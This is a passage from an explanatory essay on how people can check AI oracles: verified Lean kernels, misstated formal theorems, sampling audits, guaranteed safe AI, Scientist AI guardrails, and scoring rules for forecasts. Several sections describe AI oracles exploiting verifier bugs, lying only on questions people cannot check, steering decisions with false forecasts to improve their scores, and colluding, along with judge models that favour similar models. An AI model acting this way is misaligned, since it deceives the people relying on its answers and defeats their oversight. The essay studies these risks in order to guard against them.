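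Lean has since added four kernels, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself is inconsistent. The AI model Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof, under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. People can trust this verifier without first trusting the AI that built it, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof.

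Relying on con-leche still requires trusting some things. The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent and that the official kernel was right to accept that particular proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Compiler bugs could now let a false proof past both versions only if they occurred in both languages' compilers. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians turned to con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

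All this effort would be excessive if the only errors in proofs were people's honest mistakes, which rarely trigger a kernel bug. A capable oracle, however, could search for one. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but he reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. If an oracle might exploit a bug, the probability that the kernel has no exploitable bug matters more than how rarely it fails on ordinary proofs. Littlewood and Rushby used the same kind of probability for the simple shutdown system at Sizewell B.

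### What the formal statement says

Even a perfect kernel establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement means what people think it means.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version in the post looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, which makes *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 a counterexample.

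That mistake is harmless because no sound kernel will accept a proof of a false statement. A misstatement does more damage when it is true and much easier to prove than the original. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version subtracts the target number from the sum of the two primes and counts a result of 0 as a match, but it uses a subtraction that gives 0 instead of a negative number. The pair 3 and 3 therefore matches every even number from 6 upwards. With a target of 20, for example, 6 − 20 comes out as 0. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, since the formal statement is true. When Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, the pair gave the correct sum for only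 one, 6.

The largest release of AI mathematics so far shows how this gap arises without anyone intending to mislead. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and that more would follow. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the step after the sign error because it did not follow.

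About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counted about 38 for which the code does not state the main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean code meant the main theorem had been checked would be wrong about one time in eight.

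For the rest, somebody still has to compare the formal statements with the intended ones. On 10 October, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42% and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. A month later, the Xena post said that people had still not done the necessary tests systematically, although its author saw no reason to expect any to fail.

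Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the post's four tests and applies them to the 26 Lean files behind that website's pages. The tests check whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel agrees. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files prove. A computer can do most of the work for the last three tests, but the first usually needs a person who understands both languages.

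A Lean expert can read a short statement like Fermat's in a minute, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is good evidence because a classification has to list everything exactly, so a wrongly defined group would probably make the theorem false, but it would be poor evidence for a statement like Karazoupis's, where the mistake made the theorem easier to prove.

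Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. An AI's translation of a written proof into Lean usually counts as successful if Lean accepts it. But the AI may have proved the theorem in some other way, so acceptance doesn't show that the written proof is correct. They found a mismatch between the written argument and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem.

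How much this matters depends on what people want from the oracle. If they want to know whether the theorem is true, a valid formal proof of the right statement is enough, even if the English version is wrong. If they want to learn the method and use it elsewhere, the written argument matters, and the Lean check may not cover it. The general result has the same limits as the argument from Rice's theorem, and a mathematician can still determine what one carefully written statement means.

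People can make the statement easier to trust by writing it themselves before the oracle begins, so that the oracle supplies only the proof and cannot choose a convenient reading. They can also build the statement from definitions that many others have already used and examined, and test it on cases with known answers. Trying the number 20, for example, exposes the false Goldbach statement. But somebody has to think of the revealing case, and the protein has no accepted formal statement to test.

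### Checking a random sample

Most of an oracle's answers will come without a certificate. In their paper on controlling an oracle, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that people could investigate a random sample of its answers in depth. If they draw the sample after the oracle has answered, it cannot prepare those answers with special care. The trusted base then consists of the random draw and the people who investigate.

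Suppose a fraction *p* of the oracle's answers are wrong. The probability that 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct is about (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So if investigators check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. The same 1,000 checks are enough whether the oracle has given ten thousand answers or a billion.

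An error rate of 0.3% still allows some 3,000 errors in a million answers. That may be acceptable if the errors are small and people can correct them later. It is a poor guarantee if one wrong answer could kill thousands of people. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a million answers will contain about 100 catastrophic ones, and a sample of 1,000 will miss all of them about 90% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, investigators would have to check about three million answers and find nothing wrong.

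The method also covers only questions that somebody can answer without the oracle. If investigators can independently check 600,000 of the million answers, their sample has to come from those, and the bound doesn't apply to the other 400,000. The questions they can't check are the ones for which people most need an oracle, and they are likely to be harder, so even an honest oracle would make more mistakes on them.

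A dishonest oracle that can tell which questions people can check could lie only on the others. The random draw doesn't prevent this, because it hides only which checkable answers investigators will pick.

An audit could still discourage lies about checkable questions if the oracle loses something when investigators catch it. Suppose the oracle gains *g* from a successful lie and loses *L* from a detected one, and investigators check each answer with probability *q*. The oracle gains on average by lying when (1 − *q*)*g* is greater than *qL*. If investigators check one answer in a thousand, the loss must be at least 999 times the gain to remove that advantage. No penalty would deter a lie that puts the oracle beyond the reach of anyone who could impose one.

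### The dispute over checking and producing

Certificates and audits help most when checking an answer is much less work than producing it. AI safety researchers have argued for years about how often this is true, partly because many hope to have AI systems do safety research whose results the researchers can then judge.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. One of his examples is consumer products. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, and customers routinely compare phones without knowing how they work.

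The comparison works for what a customer can notice, such as the screen or the camera. It works much less well for a battery that will swell in its third year, or for software that secretly sends conversations to a stranger. Customers rely on reviewers, regulators and earlier buyers to find those problems, so much of the checking happens after many people have bought the phone. The first people to use an oracle's answer may have no earlier users to learn from.

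Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, took Leike's side in online debates that year and relied heavily on the example of research. Scientists often recognize a good idea that they would not have had themselves, and a field can build on its best work only because they do. The October manuscripts give him some support, since the problems had resisted mathematicians for years, yet someone found the sign error within a day of publication. But people know only about the errors that somebody has found. Researchers also discover some mistakes slowly, as later work fails to fit, which is little help with an answer that people must act on now.

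In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the intuition behind Leike's view comes from a biased set of examples. Problems in the class NP, such as finding the factors of a number, have solutions that are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. But Wentworth argued that they were selected for being easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier than solving in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops, which is trivial even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

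As with Rice's theorem, a customer can get around the halting problem by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop. This is a good reason to ask an oracle for certificates whenever they exist, but requiring a proof changes the task. An author who could easily write a program that stops must now write one whose stopping is easy to prove, and for some tasks nobody knows what the corresponding proof would look like.

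Wentworth also gave the everyday example of a portable air conditioner he had bought. Its single hose blew hot air out of the window, so warm air from outside seeped in through gaps elsewhere in the building to replace it. A second hose avoids this, but Wentworth argued that most buyers never notice the flaw and that single-hose machines get good reviews anyway. Christiano replied that the loss was smaller than Wentworth had suggested, and that a cheap, convenient machine could still be a sensible purchase. Even if Christiano was right about the loss, the example shows that people can easily feel whether a room has become cooler without knowing how much cooler a better design would have made it.

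Yudkowsky used an air conditioner too, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He imagined people in the thirteenth century studying every part of the design and still not seeing why cold air would come out, because the design relies on physics they don't know. He argued that people would be in the same position with a plan from a system that understands the world much better than they do, and that any plan whose effects they could fully work out in advance would be too weak to make the difference they need.

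The medieval builders could also build the machine, switch it on and hold a hand in front of it to feel whether it cools. Testing something can replace understanding it, and most of Leike's examples depend on this. But testing is safe only if the worst result is tolerable and appears quickly. Some household refrigerators of the 1920s used toxic gases, and leaks killed people in their homes. Those refrigerators had cooled food well until they leaked, so a builder who checked only for cold air would not have discovered the danger.

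Christiano and Leike are right about many questions, including some that no human can answer unaided, and an oracle's users can often choose to ask those questions. They can also use AI to help the checker, for example by having oracles debate each other before a weaker judge. Wentworth and Yudkowsky have the better case on new plans with hidden or delayed effects. The cancer doctors face both kinds of question. They could ask for a machine-checked proof that the software in an infusion pump never delivers more than a set dose of the protein, but no kernel can check whether that dose is safe.

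## Checking predictions of what an action will cause

If the doctors asked the oracle for a formal proof that a dose of the protein is safe, the proof would have to start from premises about how fast the liver clears the protein and how immune cells respond to it. A kernel could check the steps of the proof, but not those premises. Together, the premises form a world model, a description of how the world responds to actions, and anyone who relies on the proof has to trust that model.

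People usually test a world model by comparing its forecasts with what happens. This works well for weather, because there is a new forecast every day and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. It works less well for forecasts that guide a choice. Suppose the oracle predicts that the protein will help 60% of patients and surgery will help 20%, so the doctors use the protein. After enough patients they will know whether 60% was right, but their records won't show whether surgery would have helped 20% or 80%. A randomized trial would test both predictions, but only if people are willing to take both actions. They wouldn't release a new organism into the wild to test a forecast that it would cause a disaster.

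### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing down the world model so that people can examine what they are trusting. In this framework, the world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the output meets the specification if the world model is right.

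For the protein, the specification might cap the probability of organ damage at one in 10,000, and the verifier would have to prove that the cap holds in a model of the human body. As with a Lean proof, people would not have to trust the AI that produced the answer. They would mostly have to trust the model and the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI, and compare this to early civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a better theory of structures, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

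Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally derived from the laws of physics rank higher still. The higher-ranked models suit some problems, such as building DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which the group suggests. But they point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Those facts have to come from observation, so any model the doctors use will be partly learned from data.

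Human behaviour is another difficulty, because there may be no model of it that is both accurate and understandable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold in every case. For example, the verifier could have to show that the treatment is safe whether patients take every dose, skip some or take two at once. This avoids predicting what patients will do, but fewer treatments will pass as the list gets longer.

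Small doubts about the model also add up over time. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that covers *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per day, this lower bound is 97% for a month but only 16% for five years.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both replies are sound. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could only be a serious danger if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This shows at most that an accurate model could exist inside a powerful AI, not that human experts could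 audit one. If the experts had to accept a model because an AI vouched for it, the verifier regress would start again.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper that takes up this problem, argues that AI agents should learn models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis. It cites research in which the error from simplifying the world can be measured. A verifier could add such an error to its estimate of the risk. However, an error measured on familiar drugs may poorly predict the error for a protein unlike any of them.

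### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI weighs many possible world models by how well they explain its data, rather than depending on people to audit one. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that Scientist AI's first use could be as a guardrail around AI agents that people don't trust. When an agent proposes an action, its predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the probability is too high.

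The training data would separate facts from claims. If a company's brochure says that a compound is harmless, the data would record only that the company said so. Measurements, proofs and computed results can count as facts. The predictor then treats the compound's harmlessness as one possible explanation of what people have written about it. The hope is that it will answer a question about the compound with an estimate of the truth, whereas a model trained to imitate text might repeat the brochure's claim. Bengio and colleagues have specified what this separation must achieve but have not yet given an algorithm for it.

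A guardrail also needs a way to act when plausible theories disagree. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the expert who is right. Using the committee's highest estimate of harm would be safe, but it would let even the least plausible theory block every action. As a compromise, they multiply each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts, then use the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product.

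Suppose one theory of the protein is 98% plausible and predicts a 1% chance of serious harm, while a second is 2% plausible and predicts a 60% chance. The average estimate, weighted by plausibility, is about 2%. But multiplying each theory's plausibility by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.0098 for the first and 0.012 for the second, so the guardrail uses the second theory's estimate of 60%. If new data reduce the second theory's plausibility to 1%, its product falls to 0.006 and the guardrail switches to the first theory's estimate of 1%.

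If the alarming theory is true, the switch is a disaster. In the simplest case, with independent observations from a fixed process, the 2024 paper proves that the chosen estimate will eventually be, and remain, at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof requires the true theory to be among those considered and to have a prior probability above zero. It doesn't establish how much data is enough, and there may be very little data for a new kind of protein.

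The 2026 paper applies the guardrail to the predictor's own answers. The system withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold *α* or more. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70 and a rise from 50% to 51% as 0.04, so the rule is strict about making rare disasters more likely. The rule is cautious only if withholding an answer is the safer choice. That may not be true when cancer patients will die without a new treatment, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. Many answers that each pass this test could also add up to a large risk, and they need a further assumption to rule this out.

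Their main theorem concerns the worry that training might accidentally produce a predictor that hides dangers. It bounds the probability of getting a dangerous predictor by

*C* × *R*.

Here, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous before training begins. *R* is the largest of these shares, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They expect *R* to be small because a serious harm would take many coordinated misjudgments. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given misjudgment, and the misjudgments are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

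That number isn't very reassuring, because a single misconception about how people express distress could produce all 10,000 misjudgments, and the share of predictors with that misconception might be closer to 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but nobody can currently compute *R* or *C*. It also defines "dangerous" by the harm that an ideal reasoner would expect, given the same data and prior assumptions. If nothing in the data suggests that the protein causes infertility, a predictor that classifies it as safe doesn't count as dangerous. The trusted base therefore includes the data, the prior assumptions, the definition of harm, and the claim that real training meets the theorem's conditions.

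A predictor might also represent a danger internally without expressing it. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that his approach doesn't fully solve this problem, but argues that the system will not lie, though it may withhold knowledge. Withheld knowledge is tolerable in a guardrail if it shows up as uncertainty and the guardrail blocks uncertain actions.

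*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the original proposal, argues that an AI that never acts cannot learn how the world works, because observation alone cannot separate causes from correlations. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to come by, such as that causes usually precede effects. The predictor can also learn from other people's experiments, including randomized trials, so the objection does not hold in general. But it does apply to the protein if nobody has tested anything similar.

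The post also warns that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building a dangerous AI agent. A guardrail is supposed to catch this, provided the predictor detects the danger. The risk grows if people turn the predictor into an agent, which Bengio told Wiblin is the next step. Software could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal safely, then take that action. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover such agents or multiple interacting predictors.

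Wiblin reports the more practical criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. At the time of the interview, Bengio's nonprofit LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale Scientist AI would cost billions.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a hospital asks a trusted oracle whether a trial of the protein will recruit enough patients to finish. If the oracle announces a probability of 80%, doctors refer their patients and the trial has an 80% chance of finishing. If it announces 2%, few doctors refer patients and the chance is 2%. Either forecast would be correct once the oracle had announced it.

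Researchers call this performative prediction. Let *f*(*q*) be the probability that the trial finishes after the oracle announces *q*. A forecast is self-consistent if *f*(*q*) = *q*, and here both 80% and 2% are. Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. For example, if patients avoid a clinic whenever the oracle gives at least a 50% chance of overcrowding, and crowd into it otherwise, announcing any forecast may make it wrong.

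Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the oracle forecasts 80% or 2%, but the scoring rule can. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, which is 0 if it was certain and right, and negative otherwise. The self-consistent forecast of 80% has an expected score of about −0.50, while the forecast of 2% has an expected score of about −0.10, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict. An oracle that maximized its expected score would therefore give the trial a 2% chance of success, and the trial would usually fail, as predicted.

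In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a trusted oracle that can make the stock market rise or fall by predicting that it will. They point out that asking for whichever forecast is better for humanity would require the oracle to have the right values, and one reason to build an oracle was to avoid that requirement.

In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and a separate program uses rules to choose among the self-consistent announcements. People can audit these rules, but somebody still has to write good ones. A rule that only minimized harm to trial patients might lead the program to choose the forecast of 2%, since a trial that never finishes recruiting exposes fewer people to the protein.

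Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a different solution, the counterfactual oracle:

1. The oracle gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. With some small probability, a random draw "erases" the answer. Nobody reads it, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle.
3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

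The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected outcome in a world where nobody sees the answer. This works only if the automatic scoring system is safe from manipulation and the oracle cares only about the reward for the current question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error shrank to zero when nobody read its predictions, but not when people did. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, but the company made 7.8 once investors read the prediction. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once published, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

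The design therefore gives up some accuracy to remove the incentive to manipulate. This is worthwhile when the answer hardly affects the outcome, but the design helps less with forecasts about actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The hospital would have to commit to giving patients the protein without having read the forecast, and it should refuse if the protein might be deadly.

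A second counterfactual oracle can undo the protection. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask their own oracle to forecast the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own forecast but that people will read the other's. In the example of the company that would have made 6, suppose investors react to whichever forecast remains. If the oracles predict *x* and *y*, then *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*y* and *y* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*. The solution is *x* = *y* = 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to avoid. Erasing both answers together would prevent this, but rival companies would have to coordinate their erasures.

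### Paying forecasters against each other

Another way to deal with performative prediction is to ask for a separate forecast for each action. A forecast of what will happen if the doctors use the protein assumes that choice, so it can't become false because they chose something else. But the forecasts now determine which action the doctors choose, and a forecaster may care which one it is.

Suppose the protein would cure half of patients, while the existing drug would cure 1%. The doctors will choose whichever treatment has the better forecast, and they reward the oracle by logarithmic score. If the oracle is honest, they choose the protein, and the oracle's expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it claims that the protein would cure only 0.5% of patients, they choose the existing drug. The oracle can then predict with 99% confidence that the drug will fail, for an expected score of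 about −0.06. The oracle isn't penalized for the lie, because nobody takes the protein to test that forecast.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways an oracle could come to do this without being designed to. For example, it might search over possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever systems have the best records. An oracle trained only on historical data could also start steering once its forecasts had real effects.

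A better scoring rule for a single forecaster won't fix this. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if people always take the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can ensure that they take the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. An asymmetric rule has to encode which outcomes people want, which is one of the hard parts of making AI safe. People could also choose at random, giving every action some chance so that any lie might be exposed, but then they would sometimes have to take terrible actions.

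Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters. With two, each receives its own score minus its rival's, so the payments always add to zero. In one version, the doctors believe the more favourable of the two forecasts for each treatment and choose the treatment that looks best. The table shows what forecasters A and B can expect to receive if both are honest about the existing drug.

| Reported cure rate for the protein | Treatment chosen | A's expected payment | B's expected payment |
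|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50%, B: 50% | Protein | 0 | 0 |
| A: 0.5%, B: 50% | Protein | −1.96 | +1.96 |
| A: 0.5%, B: 0.5% | Existing drug | 0 | 0 |

If both forecasters falsely report that the protein works poorly, either can gain 1.96 by switching to the truth, because the doctors will then use the protein and the rival's forecast will prove badly wrong. Exaggerating the existing drug's benefits also fails. If both claimed that it cures 90% of patients, the doctors would choose it, but one forecaster could then gain about 2.2 by reporting the true 1%. The doctors would still choose the drug because they would believe the other forecaster.

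The mathematics shows why steering no longer pays. If the true probabilities are *q* and a forecaster reports *p*, its expected logarithmic score is

−*H*(*q*) − *D*(*q*, *p*).

*H*(*q*) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and *D*(*q*, *p*) measures how far the forecast is from the truth. A lone forecaster can improve its score by steering people towards an action with a small *H*. When A's payment is its score minus B's, *H* cancels, leaving

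*D*(*q*, *p*<sub>B</sub>) − *D*(*q*, *p*<sub>A</sub>).

An easy question raises both scores equally, so A can gain only by being closer to the truth than B.

Hudson proved that with this rule, the doctors choose the best treatment and both forecasters report honestly about it in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster could do better by changing its report alone. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get honest forecasts of this kind by accident. People can also use this method to find the best of 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons, by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking which half to keep.

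The guarantee is weaker for actions people reject. The forecasters have no reason to lie about those, but little reason to be precise. To get accurate forecasts for some of the alternatives too, people can choose at random among the actions they would be willing to take. Unlike the earlier randomized scheme, this never requires them to risk a catastrophe.

### What the forecasters have to know

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and without that assumption the incentive to steer can return. Suppose both forecasters know that the protein cures 50% of patients. A also knows that surgery cures 40%, but B believes it cures 20%. If both report what they believe, the doctors choose the protein and both forecasters receive nothing. If A instead claims that surgery cures 51%, the doctors choose surgery. A's forecast is wrong, but B's is further from the truth, so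 A can expect to gain about 0.08. The doctors end up with the worse treatment because A gains when they choose the one B is wrong about.

Hudson left the case of forecasters with different information to future theoretical work, but tested the method in a small simulation. The simulation had eight actions and eight possible outcomes, with probabilities set by a randomly generated neural network. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson deliberately trained the forecasting models in a way that let them improve their scores by influencing the choice.

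Models that trained alone became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards, but less accurate overall. The decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed steering from models that had already learned to steer. It worked best when the two forecasts came from the same model with different parts randomly switched off. This version removed more steering than taking away the incentive did.

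That version gives some evidence that the method tolerates disagreement. But random differences between two copies of a model are much milder than A's systematic advantage on surgery. The simulation also had known probabilities and a short list of outcomes. For the protein, people would have to wait years to score a forecast of five-year survival, and the scoring would ignore infertility unless it was on the list of outcomes. The method also assumes that each forecaster's only goal is its payment, so it doesn't rule out collusion between oracles with other goals.

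If the forecasters don't know the truth, competition cannot correct an error they share, even when all the other conditions hold. Suppose both forecasters learned from the same misleading trials and report that the protein cures 50% of patients, when it cures 5%. The doctors use it, most patients die, and both forecasters get the same poor score. Their reward is the difference between their scores, which is zero, just as it would be if both had been right.

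## What agreement between several oracles is worth

Shared errors are also a problem for doctors who skip the payments and just ask two oracles whether the protein is safe. If both oracles answer yes, the doctors need to know how much evidence the second yes adds.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked this question about people. A layperson hears two experts disagree, cannot judge their arguments, and must decide whether to side with the one more colleagues agree with. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is usually right, so are they, but someone who has already heard from him learns nothing more by asking them.

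Goldman's proof uses Bayes' theorem, under which the strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. When one expert accepts a claim, that strength is

P(first accepts | claim true) / P(first accepts | claim false).

If a second expert accepts the claim too, the layperson should multiply this by

P(second accepts | first accepts, claim true) / P(second accepts | first accepts, claim false).

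The second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to accept the first expert's true claims than the false ones. A blind follower accepts both with probability 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the layperson's belief should stay where it was. The multiplier is also 1 if the second expert endorses 80% of whatever the first one accepts, true or not.

Goldman described two ways a second expert could meet this condition. The second expert might reach the conclusion without relying on the first at all, for example by running a separate experiment. Or the second expert might start from the first one's reasons, look for objections the first one never considered, and find that they all fail. In both cases, the second expert had a chance to notice a mistake. Oracles could meet the condition in the same ways, so they wouldn't have to be completely independent.

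The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could treat experts as independent until they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field very often share influences. AI systems that learned from much the same text also share influences.

### Calculating the value of agreement

False agreement is the event that two checkers both accept the same false claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the fractions of false claims that two oracles accept. The error correlation *ρ* measures how far their mistakes fall on the same claims, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The rate of false agreement is

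*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap in mistakes that independent oracles would have by chance. The second term is the extra overlap from correlated mistakes, and it follows from the definition of correlation, since √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is the standard deviation of an event with probability *p*.

Suppose two oracles each accept 10% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and their mistakes are equally correlated on both kinds of claim. The table shows how often both accept a false claim, and how likely a claim is to be true once both have accepted it. That likelihood depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. For example, a new drug candidate might have a 1% chance of working before anyone asks the oracles.

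| Error correlation | Both accept a false claim | Chance the claim is true, if it began at 50% | Chance the claim is true, if it began at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98.8% | 45% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 17% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 8% |

With a correlation of 1, the second oracle adds nothing, so the bottom row also describes a single oracle. A correlation of 0.36 is well within the range researchers have measured for language models. At that level, the second oracle exposes 58% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 90% if their mistakes were independent.

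Correlation between oracles' mistakes matters more as the oracles improve. If each oracle accepts only 1% of false claims, two independent oracles would both accept about one false claim in 10,000. Two oracles with a correlation of 0.36 would both accept about 37. When two equally good oracles rarely make mistakes, the chance that one repeats a mistake the other made is close to the correlation, *ρ*. Improving both oracles makes mistakes rarer, but if the correlation stays at 0.36, the second oracle will still miss over a third of the first one's remaining mistakes.

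For larger panels, researchers often calculate the number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel. If *n* judges all have error correlation *ρ* with each other, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

This formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. It compares the variance of the average of correlated votes with the variance if the votes were independent. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/*ρ*, which is 2.8 for a correlation of 0.36. A million judges with that correlation would be worth less than three independent ones.

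### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on a separate set of 14,042. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. In the larger group of models, this happened 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the smaller group, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

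Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two very accurate models agree on most questions just because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes,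 and question difficulty explained little of this.

Models also tend to overrate other models that make similar mistakes, because a judge is likely to mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

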